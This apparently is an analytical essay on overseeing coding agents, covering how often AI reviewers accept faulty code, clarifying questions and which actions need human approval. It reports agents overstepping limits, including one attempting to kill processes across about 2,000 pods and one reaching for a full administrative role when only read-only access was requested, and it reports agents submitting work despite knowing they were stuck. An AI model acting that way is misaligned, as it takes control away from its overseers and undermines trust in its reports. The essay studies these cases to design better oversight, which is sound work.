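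The figures fit this explanation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A new user can stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, whereas someone in automatic mode has to interrupt, so interruptions would rise even if both were equally watchful. People who keep using Claude Code for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start.

Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If that 32% share also holds for experienced users, they supplied such help in only about 3% of turns. Infrequent intervention isn't necessarily bad. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

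Interrupting works best when a mistake takes time to develop. The median agent turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Someone who checks on an agent during a long turn can stop it if it starts redesigning the billing page instead of just adding a button, but a command that deletes the invoices may finish before anyone looks.

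## Whether agents can review other agents' code

In Anthropic's experiment, software stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But reviewing code is harder than spotting dangerous commands, which often look dangerous, because a faulty change can be tidy and well documented and pass every test. Many teams rely on agents for review anyway. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent. OpenAI made human review optional on its million-line project, and 47% of respondents to LeadDev's survey have agents review their own code.

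### Working, wanted and maintainable

A reviewer of the billing export has to check that it works, that it does what the company wanted, and that other developers can change it later. Tests mostly help with the first. They can show that a comma in a customer's name no longer shifts the row, but not whether the company wanted refunds in the file, unless somebody who knew the answer wrote a test for it. They also show almost nothing about how easy the code will be to change.

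An agent can review code for all three aims, but it can judge what the company wanted only if it has that information. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers traced wrong comments from AI reviewers to project knowledge that nobody had written down, and 28% to code or documents outside the pull request. More than half gave their AI reviewers written instructions for the repository or team.

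Maintainers often reject code that passes its tests. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests by agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, and a sample of human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They didn't know which were which. They rejected 32% of the human-written fixes, so some rejections were a matter of taste. After adjustment for this, the rejection rate for the agents' test-passing changes was still about half. Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and couldn't respond to comments, so the share may be lower today.

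A passing test may not check what the pull request is meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' changes that were supposed to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 merged changes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. A team can catch this with little effort by running each new test on the old code, where it should fail.

### How many faults agents find

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten current models review code from real open-source projects, 21,800 reviews in all. They collected faulty changes that coding agents had submitted as finished, and paired each with a correct version of the same change by the same agent. The reviewers saw one version at a time, didn't know who had written it, and could write and run their own tests. These are the results for five of the ten:

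| Reviewer | Faulty code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected most of the code it reviewed, but it accepted about 40% of the faulty code and 42% of the correct code, so its verdicts were almost worthless. Opus 5.5 did best, but still let through more than three-quarters of the faults. These faults were hard to find, because the agents that wrote the code had already tested it without noticing them. But a reviewer in a real team would mostly face similar faults, since coding agents usually fix the obvious ones before they submit.

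*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports somewhat better results from three Claude 5.5 models. The models reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but stricter tests and a further check of the labels marked 55 as wrong. The models accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones, depending on the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work it does before answering. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high.

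An Opus review at medium effort cost about nine cents. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, the review lowers the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 16.7% to 9.1%. That is good value, but it leaves many faults for someone else to find.

The stricter tests may also have been too strict. A model compared them with the original requests and judged that 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed on something the request didn't require. It found only six that clearly broke the request, and Opus at medium or high effort caught five of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but agents may review much better when the request makes clear what counts as a fault. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), an agent that could run code judged small programs with precise descriptions. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the 143 correct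 ones.

Reviewers sometimes noticed a defect and approved the change anyway. Of the 290 reviews in which Shen and colleagues' models accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect in their comments. The reviewer may have decided that the request didn't cover the defect. A person who knew what the company wanted could have settled that question in seconds, but a team that reads only the verdict would never see the comment.

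Human reviewers also miss faults. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 174 defects that had entered open-source projects through merged pull requests, so any people who reviewed those changes had let the defects through. The best agents found about a third. GPT-5.2, one of the two strongest models tested as reviewers, found 46% of the most serious defects when it could criticize and revise its own review.

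The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful. Developers could therefore be pleased with a reviewer's comments without knowing how many defects it misses.

### What a false alarm costs

Developers reject many comments from automated reviewers. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied responses to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer, and found that developers rejected 56.3% of its reviews and accepted 36.4%. They dismissed 35.8% of its reports of functional defects as invalid. Some of those reports may have been correct, but a person still had to spend time on each one.

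False alarms do less harm if an agent deals with them. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents projects of 20 requests, with each request building on the code from earlier ones. When the agents were told that a request had failed and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59% of the projects on average instead of 51%. In a related test, the researchers sent randomly chosen correct submissions back to two GPT models for repair. The code still worked after about 98% of these needless repairs. Sending back one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, but sending back half of them cancelled most of the gain from allowing repairs.

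A team can therefore tolerate a somewhat overcautious reviewer if its objections go to the coding agent. But the GPT models in the table rejected around half of the correct code, which is too much even then.

### When a model reviews its own work

An agent that reviews its own code should at least do so in a new session. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 write code changes and then rate how likely each change was to be correct. In a new session, a model rated a randomly chosen correct change above a randomly chosen wrong one 99% of the time. In the conversation where the model had written the code, this fell to 89–92%, mainly because the model overrated its wrong changes. Simply telling a model that it had written the code didn't have this effect. The models had written each change in a single step without running it, which probably made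 the faults easier to spot and so raised the accuracy in new sessions.

Some models remain lenient towards their own code even in a new session. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of their own faulty code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' faulty code. The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code than of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own faulty code and 75% of other models'. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference.

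The cause may be style. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku preferred its own solutions to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but DeepSeek also preferred Claude's 64% of the time. Claude's solutions had more documentation, and the preference mostly disappeared once the researchers gave all the code the same format. The models were choosing between two solutions, so the experiment doesn't fully explain why they approve faults in their own code.

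A natural remedy is to have a different model do the review. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tried this on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and submitted either the original program or a corrected version. The table shows the share of final programs that passed all the tests:

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
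|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Review by a different model helped only when the reviewer was the stronger model. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, its changes fixed three that had failed but broke 13 that had passed. Claude's reviews did improve GPT-5.5's programs, but that pairing cost 44 cents per problem, while Claude alone did slightly better for 23 cents. A team with access to both models would have done better to let Claude, the stronger one, write the code.

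A second reviewer also adds less if it misses the same faults as the first. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that both miss is the product of the shares each one misses. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. With independent misses, about 13 changes would have got past both (26/55 × 28/55 × 55), but 21 did. Both models come from one company, and some of the 21 may not have been real faults, so other pairs may overlap less.

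*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some evidence that a review by a different model helps. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the writing model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the best other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also had doubts about the origin of some of the records.

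### How the Claude Code team stopped reviewing some files

Despite such results, the team that builds Claude Code at Anthropic no longer has people review every change. Two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, described the transition to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. It took more than six months and went roughly as follows:

1. People reviewed every change, so the team could compare the automated reviewer's findings with theirs.
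2. Where the automated reviewer caught 100% of the issues in certain files, people stopped reviewing changes to those files.
3. When a change causes an incident, the team works out how the automated reviewer could have caught it, and adds the change to a test set.
4. Before the team adopts a new version of the reviewer or a new model, it runs the test set to make sure that the results haven't become worse.
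5. Each critical part of the product, such as its core or its standing instructions to the model, has an owner who must approve every change to it.

Expanding automated review only where it has a good record is more careful than switching to it all at once. The weakness is that the 100% figure can count only faults that somebody discovered. If a set of files had 30 faults, and people and the automated reviewer found the same 20, the reviewer would score 100% despite missing a third of the faults.

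Even if people discover every fault, a short record proves little. Let p be the chance that the reviewer misses a fault. It catches n independent faults in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the "rule of three" because −ln 0.05 is about 3. A reviewer that has caught 30 faults in a row might still miss up to about 10% of faults. To be reasonably sure that it misses no more than 1%, the team would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, far more faults than most files will ever have.

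If a team picks out the files where a reviewer has caught every known fault, it will tend to overestimate how well the reviewer does on them. If a reviewer catches 80% of faults everywhere, and 100 files have five known faults each, it will catch all five in about 33 files by luck alone (0.8^5 = 0.33). If the team stops human review for those 33, the reviewer will still miss one fault in five there. The team would do better to judge groups of similar files together, or to test the reviewer on new faults after choosing the files.

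A test case also stops counting towards n once the team has adjusted the reviewer to catch the fault in it, because catching that fault again shows only that the reviewer hasn't got worse. When people stop reading a file, they discover its faults only through incidents and complaints. An export that leaks other customers' invoices might go unnoticed for months. To get new evidence, a team can plant faults, as Anthropic did with commands, or have people read a random sample of the changes that no longer need their approval.

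The manufacturer Beko reported that developers resolved 73.8% of its automated reviewer's comments. But *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a comment doesn't prove that anyone repaired the fault.

### Merging low-risk changes at Meta

Meta decides which changes need a person mainly by their risk. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe RADAR, a system that merges some changes without human review. Many of them come from agents that follow a "runbook", a set of standing instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. Such a change has to pass every one of these steps:

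1. **The runbook's record.** Over the past 60 days, its changes must have caused no incidents, and people must have undone or rejected few of them. Each runbook also has a daily limit, and Meta permanently blocks some that have caused incidents.
2. **Fixed rules.** RADAR excludes certain code altogether, including code subject to financial-reporting law.
3. **A risk score.** A model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Normally only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% for runbooks with a strong record.
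4. **An agent's review.** The agent must place every part of the change in a safe category, such as added logging, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten.
5. **A delay.** The change waits for a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it.

If a change fails any of the checks, it goes to a human reviewer. RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them by the time of the paper. Developers undid the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate of other changes, and the changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. The median review also took 35% less time than when people did it. (The paper says that the total time to finish a change fell by over 330%, which is impossible.)

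RADAR gets the safest changes, so its low incident rate doesn't show that it reviews better than people. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score's aim with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause about 13 times as many incidents per change as the rest, regardless of who reviewed them. The comparison also includes changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't merge. To isolate the effect of automated review, Meta would have to send some eligible changes to people at random. Still, the results are good evidence that a large company can merge hundreds of thousands of selected changes this way without a surge in incidents.

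Careful selection also makes a weak reviewer less of a problem. If one incoming change in six is faulty, an agent that accepts 77% of faulty code, as Opus 5.5 did in the table above, lets through about 128 faulty changes per thousand reviewed. If selection has already reduced the faulty share to one in a hundred, the agent lets through only about eight. An agent in RADAR's position also can't overrule the other checks, so its mistakes matter only when all of those checks pass the change too.

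### A "mechanical" change that wasn't

All this depends on sorting the changes correctly. The software company Athena reports in *What code review becomes* (2026) that its volume of commits and pull requests grew about 32-fold after agents joined its engineering team, with no increase in staff. A senior engineer reviews changes to the database's structure and other changes that could do a lot of damage, while mechanical refactoring gets a quick pass with automated checks. The company's first production incident since agents joined happened because a change was wrongly sorted as mechanical.

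Athena doesn't describe the change, but suppose an agent moves the billing export's database query into a function that several pages share. If the shared function doesn't filter by customer, the export will include every customer's invoices, even though the change looks like pure reorganization. To know that the change is safe, someone has to understand what the old query did, which is the work the quick pass was supposed to save. Labeling the change as mechanical can also make things worse by giving the reviewer less reason to look for anything else.

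Athena requires every agent's pull request to begin by stating which behavior changed and what cannot have changed. The review checks that statement. In the example, the agent would have to state that every customer still gets the same invoices, and a test with two customers would prove it wrong. This works only if the statement covers the behavior that broke, and an agent that has overlooked the filter may not think to include it.

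Sorting changes by what they could damage is safer than sorting them by what kind of change they seem to be. Osmani recommends basing the depth of review on a change's "blast radius", meaning what happens if it breaks. Software can detect that a change touches the invoice query and send it to the owner of the billing code, however the agent describes the change. But people will also be sent many harmless changes to billing code. Athena admits that "some days the queue wins", and its reviewers already suffer from fatigue.

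## When an agent should stop and ask about the task

When a reviewing agent can't tell whether a request covers a defect, someone could have settled that before the coder started. A question about the task is different from a permission prompt, because approving an agent's commands doesn't tell it what the user wants. A user could rightly approve every command while the agent builds the wrong export.

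### Three gaps in one ticket

The ticket "Add a CSV export to the billing page" leaves at least three things open. The first is the currency format, which the agent should look up in the project's list of decisions. The second is which customers' invoices to include. The agent can safely export only the signed-in customer's, because a developer can later let support staff export everyone's if the company wants that, whereas including too many invoices would leak data. The third is whether the agent can change the database, for example by adding a column that marks refunds. If it doesn't know, it should ask, because other programs may depend on the same table, and perhaps only the person responsible for it knows which ones.

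About half of what users leave out may already be in the project. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the task turned out to need. Users later added useful requirements, and the agent could have inferred 52% of these from the project.

Agents often miss requirements that are in the project but not in the instruction. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks in which the project contained every requirement but the first instruction covered at most two out of five. In their main example, a user asks for a module that retries failed payments. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. With complete instructions, eight leading models solved 61% to 83% of the tasks at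 the first attempt. With partial instructions, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 64% to 11%. Writing a plan first didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested that way. Asking the simulated user wouldn't have helped either, because it didn't know the missing requirements. In a quarter of 100 failed runs, the agent had replaced a rule in the project's records with one of its own.

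### What an answer is worth

When the answer isn't in the project, the agent has to decide whether it is worth a person's time. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of learning something before acting its value of information. Let p be the chance that the answer would change the work, L the loss from a wrong guess, A the cost of the person's attention, and D the cost of the delay. The agent should ask when

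p × L > A + D.

Suppose an engineer's time costs $2 a minute and each answer takes five minutes, including the interruption. If the delay costs another $2, a question costs $12. With invented figures for the billing ticket, the rule gives these results:

| Question | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Ask? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Which currency format, after reading the project's files? | 1% | $60 | $0.60 | No |
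| In what order should the columns appear? | 50% | $5 | $2.50 | No |
| Should the file include refunds? | 40% | $60 | $24 | Yes |
| May the database change? | 5% | $2,000 | $100 | Yes |

The agent should ask only about the database, even though it is much less sure about the columns, because a wrong guess about the database could break other programs.

In practice, the agent has to estimate p and L itself. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that applied such a rule to a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. But in *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), customer service agents using an adapted version demanded slightly more of users' attention than agents that could ask freely, and completed slightly less of their tasks. The rule is sound,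 but agents may not estimate p and L well enough to follow it.

### Before the work depends on the answer

The same question becomes less useful as work builds on the guess. Suppose the $60 loss in the refund example consists of four steps (planning, coding, testing and reviewing) that each cost $15 to redo. Asking before planning costs $12 and avoids an expected loss of $24. After three steps, asking still costs $12, but if the guess was wrong, the team already has $45 of work to redo. Asking then can save only the last step, worth 0.4 × $15 = $6 on average, so it isn't worthwhile unless the mistake might otherwise reach customers.

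After several handoffs, the agents may also be unaware that a question was left open. A coding agent that reads "show refunds as negative amounts" in a plan has no reason to suspect that the planner guessed.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how the timing of clarification affects success by giving agents the missing information at fixed points in a run. In short tasks with various online tools, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through succeeded 78% of the time. The success rate fell to 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through and to 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through, about the same as when they never learned it (40%).

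Late answers were more useful in software tasks. Agents that learned the goal early solved 86% of tasks, those that learned it near the end solved 71%, and those that never learned it solved 46%. These software results contradict Gulati and colleagues' own conclusion that an answer after the halfway point is worse than none. Each figure comes from at most 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. Wasted work rose more steadily, from 0.7 unnecessary actions before an early answer to 10.4 before a late one.

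But an agent can't ask everything at the start, because it discovers many of the gaps only by working. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 database tasks with important information missing. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. The best time to ask is therefore usually after exploring the project but before changing anything.

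### Whether agents notice what is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a model to shorten the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified so that important details were missing. Agents could question a simulated user, GPT-4o, which had the full report. When their instructions required them to ask questions, agents solved up to 74% more problems than when they worked from the short report alone. Under the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full report.

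The agents were much worse at deciding for themselves whether to ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them a mixture of short and full reports and told them they could ask if anything was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the short reports and 8% of the full ones. When the instructions stressed that questions were critical to success, it asked about 82% of the short reports and 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions. The short reports were also vaguer than most incomplete reports from real users, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

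Newer models had similar trouble in *HiL-Bench*, where people removed or confused three to five pieces of information in each task. The table shows results for its 150 software tasks. A model solved a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
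| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the problem, because an agent had to fill every gap to succeed. An agent with a 70% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four in only 24% of attempts (0.7^4). Even counted gap by gap, though, the models did poorly, asking about only roughly a third of the gaps. Claude sometimes recognized in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

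Models vary widely in how often they ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from 100 software tasks. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of its runs, and the option to ask raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs, and its success rate was 79% with or without the option.

Training can improve how an agent asks questions. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a small model for relevant questions and penalized it for irrelevant ones, it became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks.

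Simulated users answered the questions in all these experiments. They reply immediately and don't get tired of questions, so the gains reflect the value of good answers more than the benefit a team would get from asking busy colleagues.

### Questions nobody needed

About half to three-quarters of the models' questions in the table were irrelevant. Some needless questions are about things the agent could look up. In *Ambig-SWE*, the models got file locations from the user in 9% to 31% of tasks, although they could have found them in the code. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, asked a third fewer questions than Qwen 3 Coder, and learned almost as much.

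Other questions are too technical for the user, who can usually share an error message but may not know the order in which the program's internal parts run. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) counted a question as answerable if the full problem report contained the answer, and only about 37% of GPT-5's questions met that test. The researchers trained a small model to ask about useful things that users were likely to know. A coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks with this model's questions, which averaged 3.0 per task, compared with 35.6% with GPT-5's, which averaged 5.1, and 22.4% with no questions. When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, only two percentage points above asking no questions.

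An agent can also test whether an answer would change anything before it asks. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, do this in four steps:

1. A model lists possible questions, with two plausible answers to each.
2. It drops any question that has nothing to do with what the program should do, or that the request already answers.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups give different results. At least two programs in a group must agree, so that a single faulty program doesn't count as a difference.
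4. After each reply, it checks which questions still need an answer.

The agent would ask about refunds, because the programs would produce files with different rows, but not about what to name the function, because the files would be identical either way. In tests on short programming tasks, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the necessary questions on its own and 37% with *CONTRA*. The share of its questions that were necessary fell from 59% to 50%.

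This improved the final programs only slightly. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete tasks with *CONTRA* and 62.5% without it. The method still missed most of the necessary questions, and an agent that gets the right answer can still write faulty code. A difference in results also doesn't show that the user would care about it. Changing the order of the columns alters the file, but asking about it may not be worth $12.

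### Joint planning and requests for help

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system for web tasks, lets people answer questions at two stages. The user and the system first revise a plan together, and the system can ask for help later if it gets stuck. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports a test on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The test used two kinds of simulated user, both language models. One was more capable than the system's agents, and the other was equally capable but had extra information about the task. The second is closer to the billing ticket, where a person may be no better at programming than the agent but knows whether the company wants refunds in the file. The test can't show how well the system works with people who are busy or unsure of what they want.

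*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on twelve employees of a large technology company who used the system. Some changed the plan after the system had given its "Final Answer". People evidently discover some of what they want only when they see a result, so even a careful agent can't learn every requirement by asking in advance.

### Fewer and better interruptions

The simplest way to reduce interruptions is to limit the number of questions, which Squad can do. In customer-service experiments by Zhang and colleagues, limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the task score they got with unlimited questions. Checking each question against the user's earlier answers reduced the demand by another 13%, with little further loss. But an agent that has used up its limit on questions about column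 order can't ask about the database, so a team should exempt questions where a wrong guess would do serious harm.

Telling agents that the user is busy has a similar effect. In one test in *LHAW*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when its instructions described a user waiting to help, and 124 when they described a busy executive. It still got about two-thirds of the benefit in the second case.

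The drawback of *batching* questions is that one answer can make another question unnecessary. When Fang and colleagues removed the check after each reply, the share of necessary questions fell from 36% to 21% for one model. An agent can avoid some of this by asking conditional questions, such as "Should the file include refunds? If so, should they be negative amounts?" It should still list unrelated questions separately, because combining several into one was the most common fault Pu and colleagues found in agents' questions.

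An agent that continues with other work while it waits for an answer should leave whatever depends on that answer until last. For the export, it can first build the function that writes the file, which is the same with or without refunds, and then choose the rows.

*Proceeding on a recorded assumption* can cost less than either asking or guessing silently. The coder could include refunds, make the choice a one-line setting, and write this in the pull request: "The ticket doesn't mention refunds. I included them as negative amounts. To leave them out, change this setting." Suppose the reviewer takes 30 seconds to read the note, which costs $1, and a correction costs $10. The expected cost is then $1 + 0.4 × $10 = $5, compared with $12 for asking and $24 for a silent guess. This works only if someone reads the note before the release and the assumption is still easy to correct by then, which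 may not be true of an assumption about the database.

Without help, agents rarely record what a request left open, what they chose and what else they could have done. When Fang and colleagues had Claude Code make 40 small changes to existing projects and explain its decisions, only 2.9% of the decisions it reported came with all three. Adding a program that independently reviewed the changes raised this to 46.3%. Of the 262 decisions the program listed, 116 were missing from the agent's own report. In one demonstration, the extra checks cost 23 cents, on top of 47 cents for the coding. Fang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether developers catch more mistakes with these reports.

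*Sending the question to whoever knows the answer* also matters, because the rule above assumes that the person can answer. If the chance of a useful answer is s, asking pays only when

s × p × L > A + D.

Suppose the developer supervising the agent has a 30% chance of knowing whether customers want refunds in the file, and the account manager has a 90% chance. Asking the developer has an expected benefit of $7.20, and asking the account manager has one of $21.60. If each question costs $12, only the account manager is worth asking. A team could keep a list of who decides what, so that the orchestrator can send each question to the right person.

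Sometimes another agent has the missing information. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues) traces many failures in teams of agents to missing or garbled information at handoffs, and proposes a component that asks for clarification there. If the planner read the currency rule but left it out of its instructions, the coder can get it from the planner without interrupting a person. But if the planner only guessed about refunds, its answer would repeat the guess and make it seem more authoritative, so the planner should also say where its answer came from.

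## Which actions should wait for a person's approval

Some actions should wait until a person approves them, because a note in the pull request comes too late if the agent has already deleted invoices that have no backup or emailed invoices to the wrong customers. But people read approval prompts less carefully as they get more of them, so a team should keep its list of such actions short.

### Four questions about an action

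To decide whether an action should wait for a person's approval, a team can ask whether anyone can undo it, how far its harm can spread, whether software can verify the result, and whether the agent has authority for it. No single answer is enough to decide.

Whether an action needs approval should depend on how much harm it could do as well as whether it can be reversed. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable effort or expense. If every irreversible action needed approval, an agent would have to ask before deleting its own scratch files. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class. The agent couldn't reverse this, but the harm was small. Reversible actions can do much more damage. At Anthropic, an agent tried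 to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check blocked the commands. Without it, Anthropic could presumably have restarted the jobs, but it would have lost expensive computing time.

An action's spread doesn't determine how much harm it does. Deleting the only copy of one customer's invoices does permanent harm even though it affects only that customer, whereas a new button color reaches every customer and harms nobody. The spread can also be hard to see from where the agent is working, as when it adds a column to a table that other programs read.

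*Verification.* Software can check that a change to the database kept every row, or that each customer's export contains only that customer's invoices. If the checks are good and run before the action takes effect, a person's approval may add little. But a check that confirms a command will delete exactly 4,200 invoices may not show whether the company still needs them for tax records.

Having access to something doesn't give an agent permission to use it. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, an agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Even clear permission doesn't make an action safe, since a user may order the deletion of a test database that turns out to hold live data. People also can't grant authority they don't have. A developer can approve changes to the company's code, but not entry to another organization's server.

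For the team with the billing page, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | How far can harm spread? | Can software verify it? | Does the agent have authority? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the export in a separate copy of the code | Yes | Only that copy | Mostly, with tests | Yes, from the ticket | Go ahead |
| Delete a scratch file it created | No | Only that copy | Yes | Yes | Go ahead |
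| Add a column to the live invoice table | Usually, until other programs use it | Every program that reads the table | Partly | Unclear | Ask the table's owner |
| Delete old invoices from the live database | Only with a working backup | Many customers | Not whether the company needs them | Only if someone asked for it | Ask, showing what will disappear |
| Use an administrator's password it found in a file | Not always | Everything the password opens | No | No | Block |

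The team should block the use of the password instead of asking for approval, because someone approving in a hurry would give the agent far more access than the task needs. If the agent needs access to another system, a person can give it a password with narrower access.

### What an approval is worth

The questions show which actions are dangerous, but not whether asking a person is worth the trouble. For that, let p be the chance that a harmful action has passed the automatic checks, h the chance that the person stops it, and L the loss if nobody does. As with questions about the task, A is the cost of the person's attention and D the cost of the delay. Approval is worth adding when

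p × h × L > A + D.

L depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the action and how far its harm can spread. Verification and clear authority lower p. The value of h depends on the person and on how much information the prompt gives them.

Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful and has passed the checks, so p = 0.001. The other figures are also only illustrative:

| | Habitual click | Careful release review |
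|---|---:|---:|
| Chance that the person stops the harm (h) | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Loss (L) | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Value of the approval (p × h × L) | $2.50 | $400 |

Anthropic's testers stopped about 5% of the commands that software had missed, which corresponds to an h of 0.05. If an engineer's time costs $2 a minute, a five-second click costs 17 cents, well below the $2.50 the approval is worth. But the approval can easily cost more than it is worth if the prompt interrupts other work or leaves the agent waiting. A p of one in a thousand is also high for everyday commands. If only one in 100,000 is harmful, the approval is worth 2.5 cents.

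The release review is worth 160 times as much, because the loss is 20 times larger and the reviewer is eight times as likely to prevent it. An hour of careful reading costs $120, which leaves $280 to cover the cost of delay. If delaying the release costs $500 a day, the team should finish the review within about 13 hours.

A team has to apply the rule to all its approvals together, because adding prompts can lower h for the others. If 50 routine prompts tire the engineer enough to lower h in the release review from 0.4 to 0.3, the review is worth $100 less. That loss is $2 per prompt, which offsets most of the $2.50 each prompt was worth.

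### When a loss is rare and very large

The rule is hardest to use for disasters, where it matters most, because a team has little experience of them. If 1,000 releases have gone out without serious harm, p could still plausibly be as high as 0.003, by the rule of three from the section on code review. The release review could then be worth $1,200 instead of $400, or almost nothing if p is close to zero. To be reasonably sure that p is below one in a million, the team would need about three million harmless releases.

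Past losses can also be a poor guide to L. Suppose 999 out of every thousand harmful actions cost $1,000 each, and the remaining one costs $100 million. The average loss is about $101,000. But if a team has seen 100 incidents, there is a 90% chance that all of them were small (0.999^100). The team would then estimate the average at $1,000, about a hundred times too low. Past losses also become less relevant when a team adopts a new model or gives an old one new access.

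A team can often avoid estimating p exactly by working out how high it must be for approval to pay:

p > (A + D) / (h × L).

For an hour-long release review with no cost of delay, the threshold is 120/(0.4 × 1,000,000) = 0.0003, or about one release in 3,300. The engineers only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that threshold, though even that judgment may be a guess.

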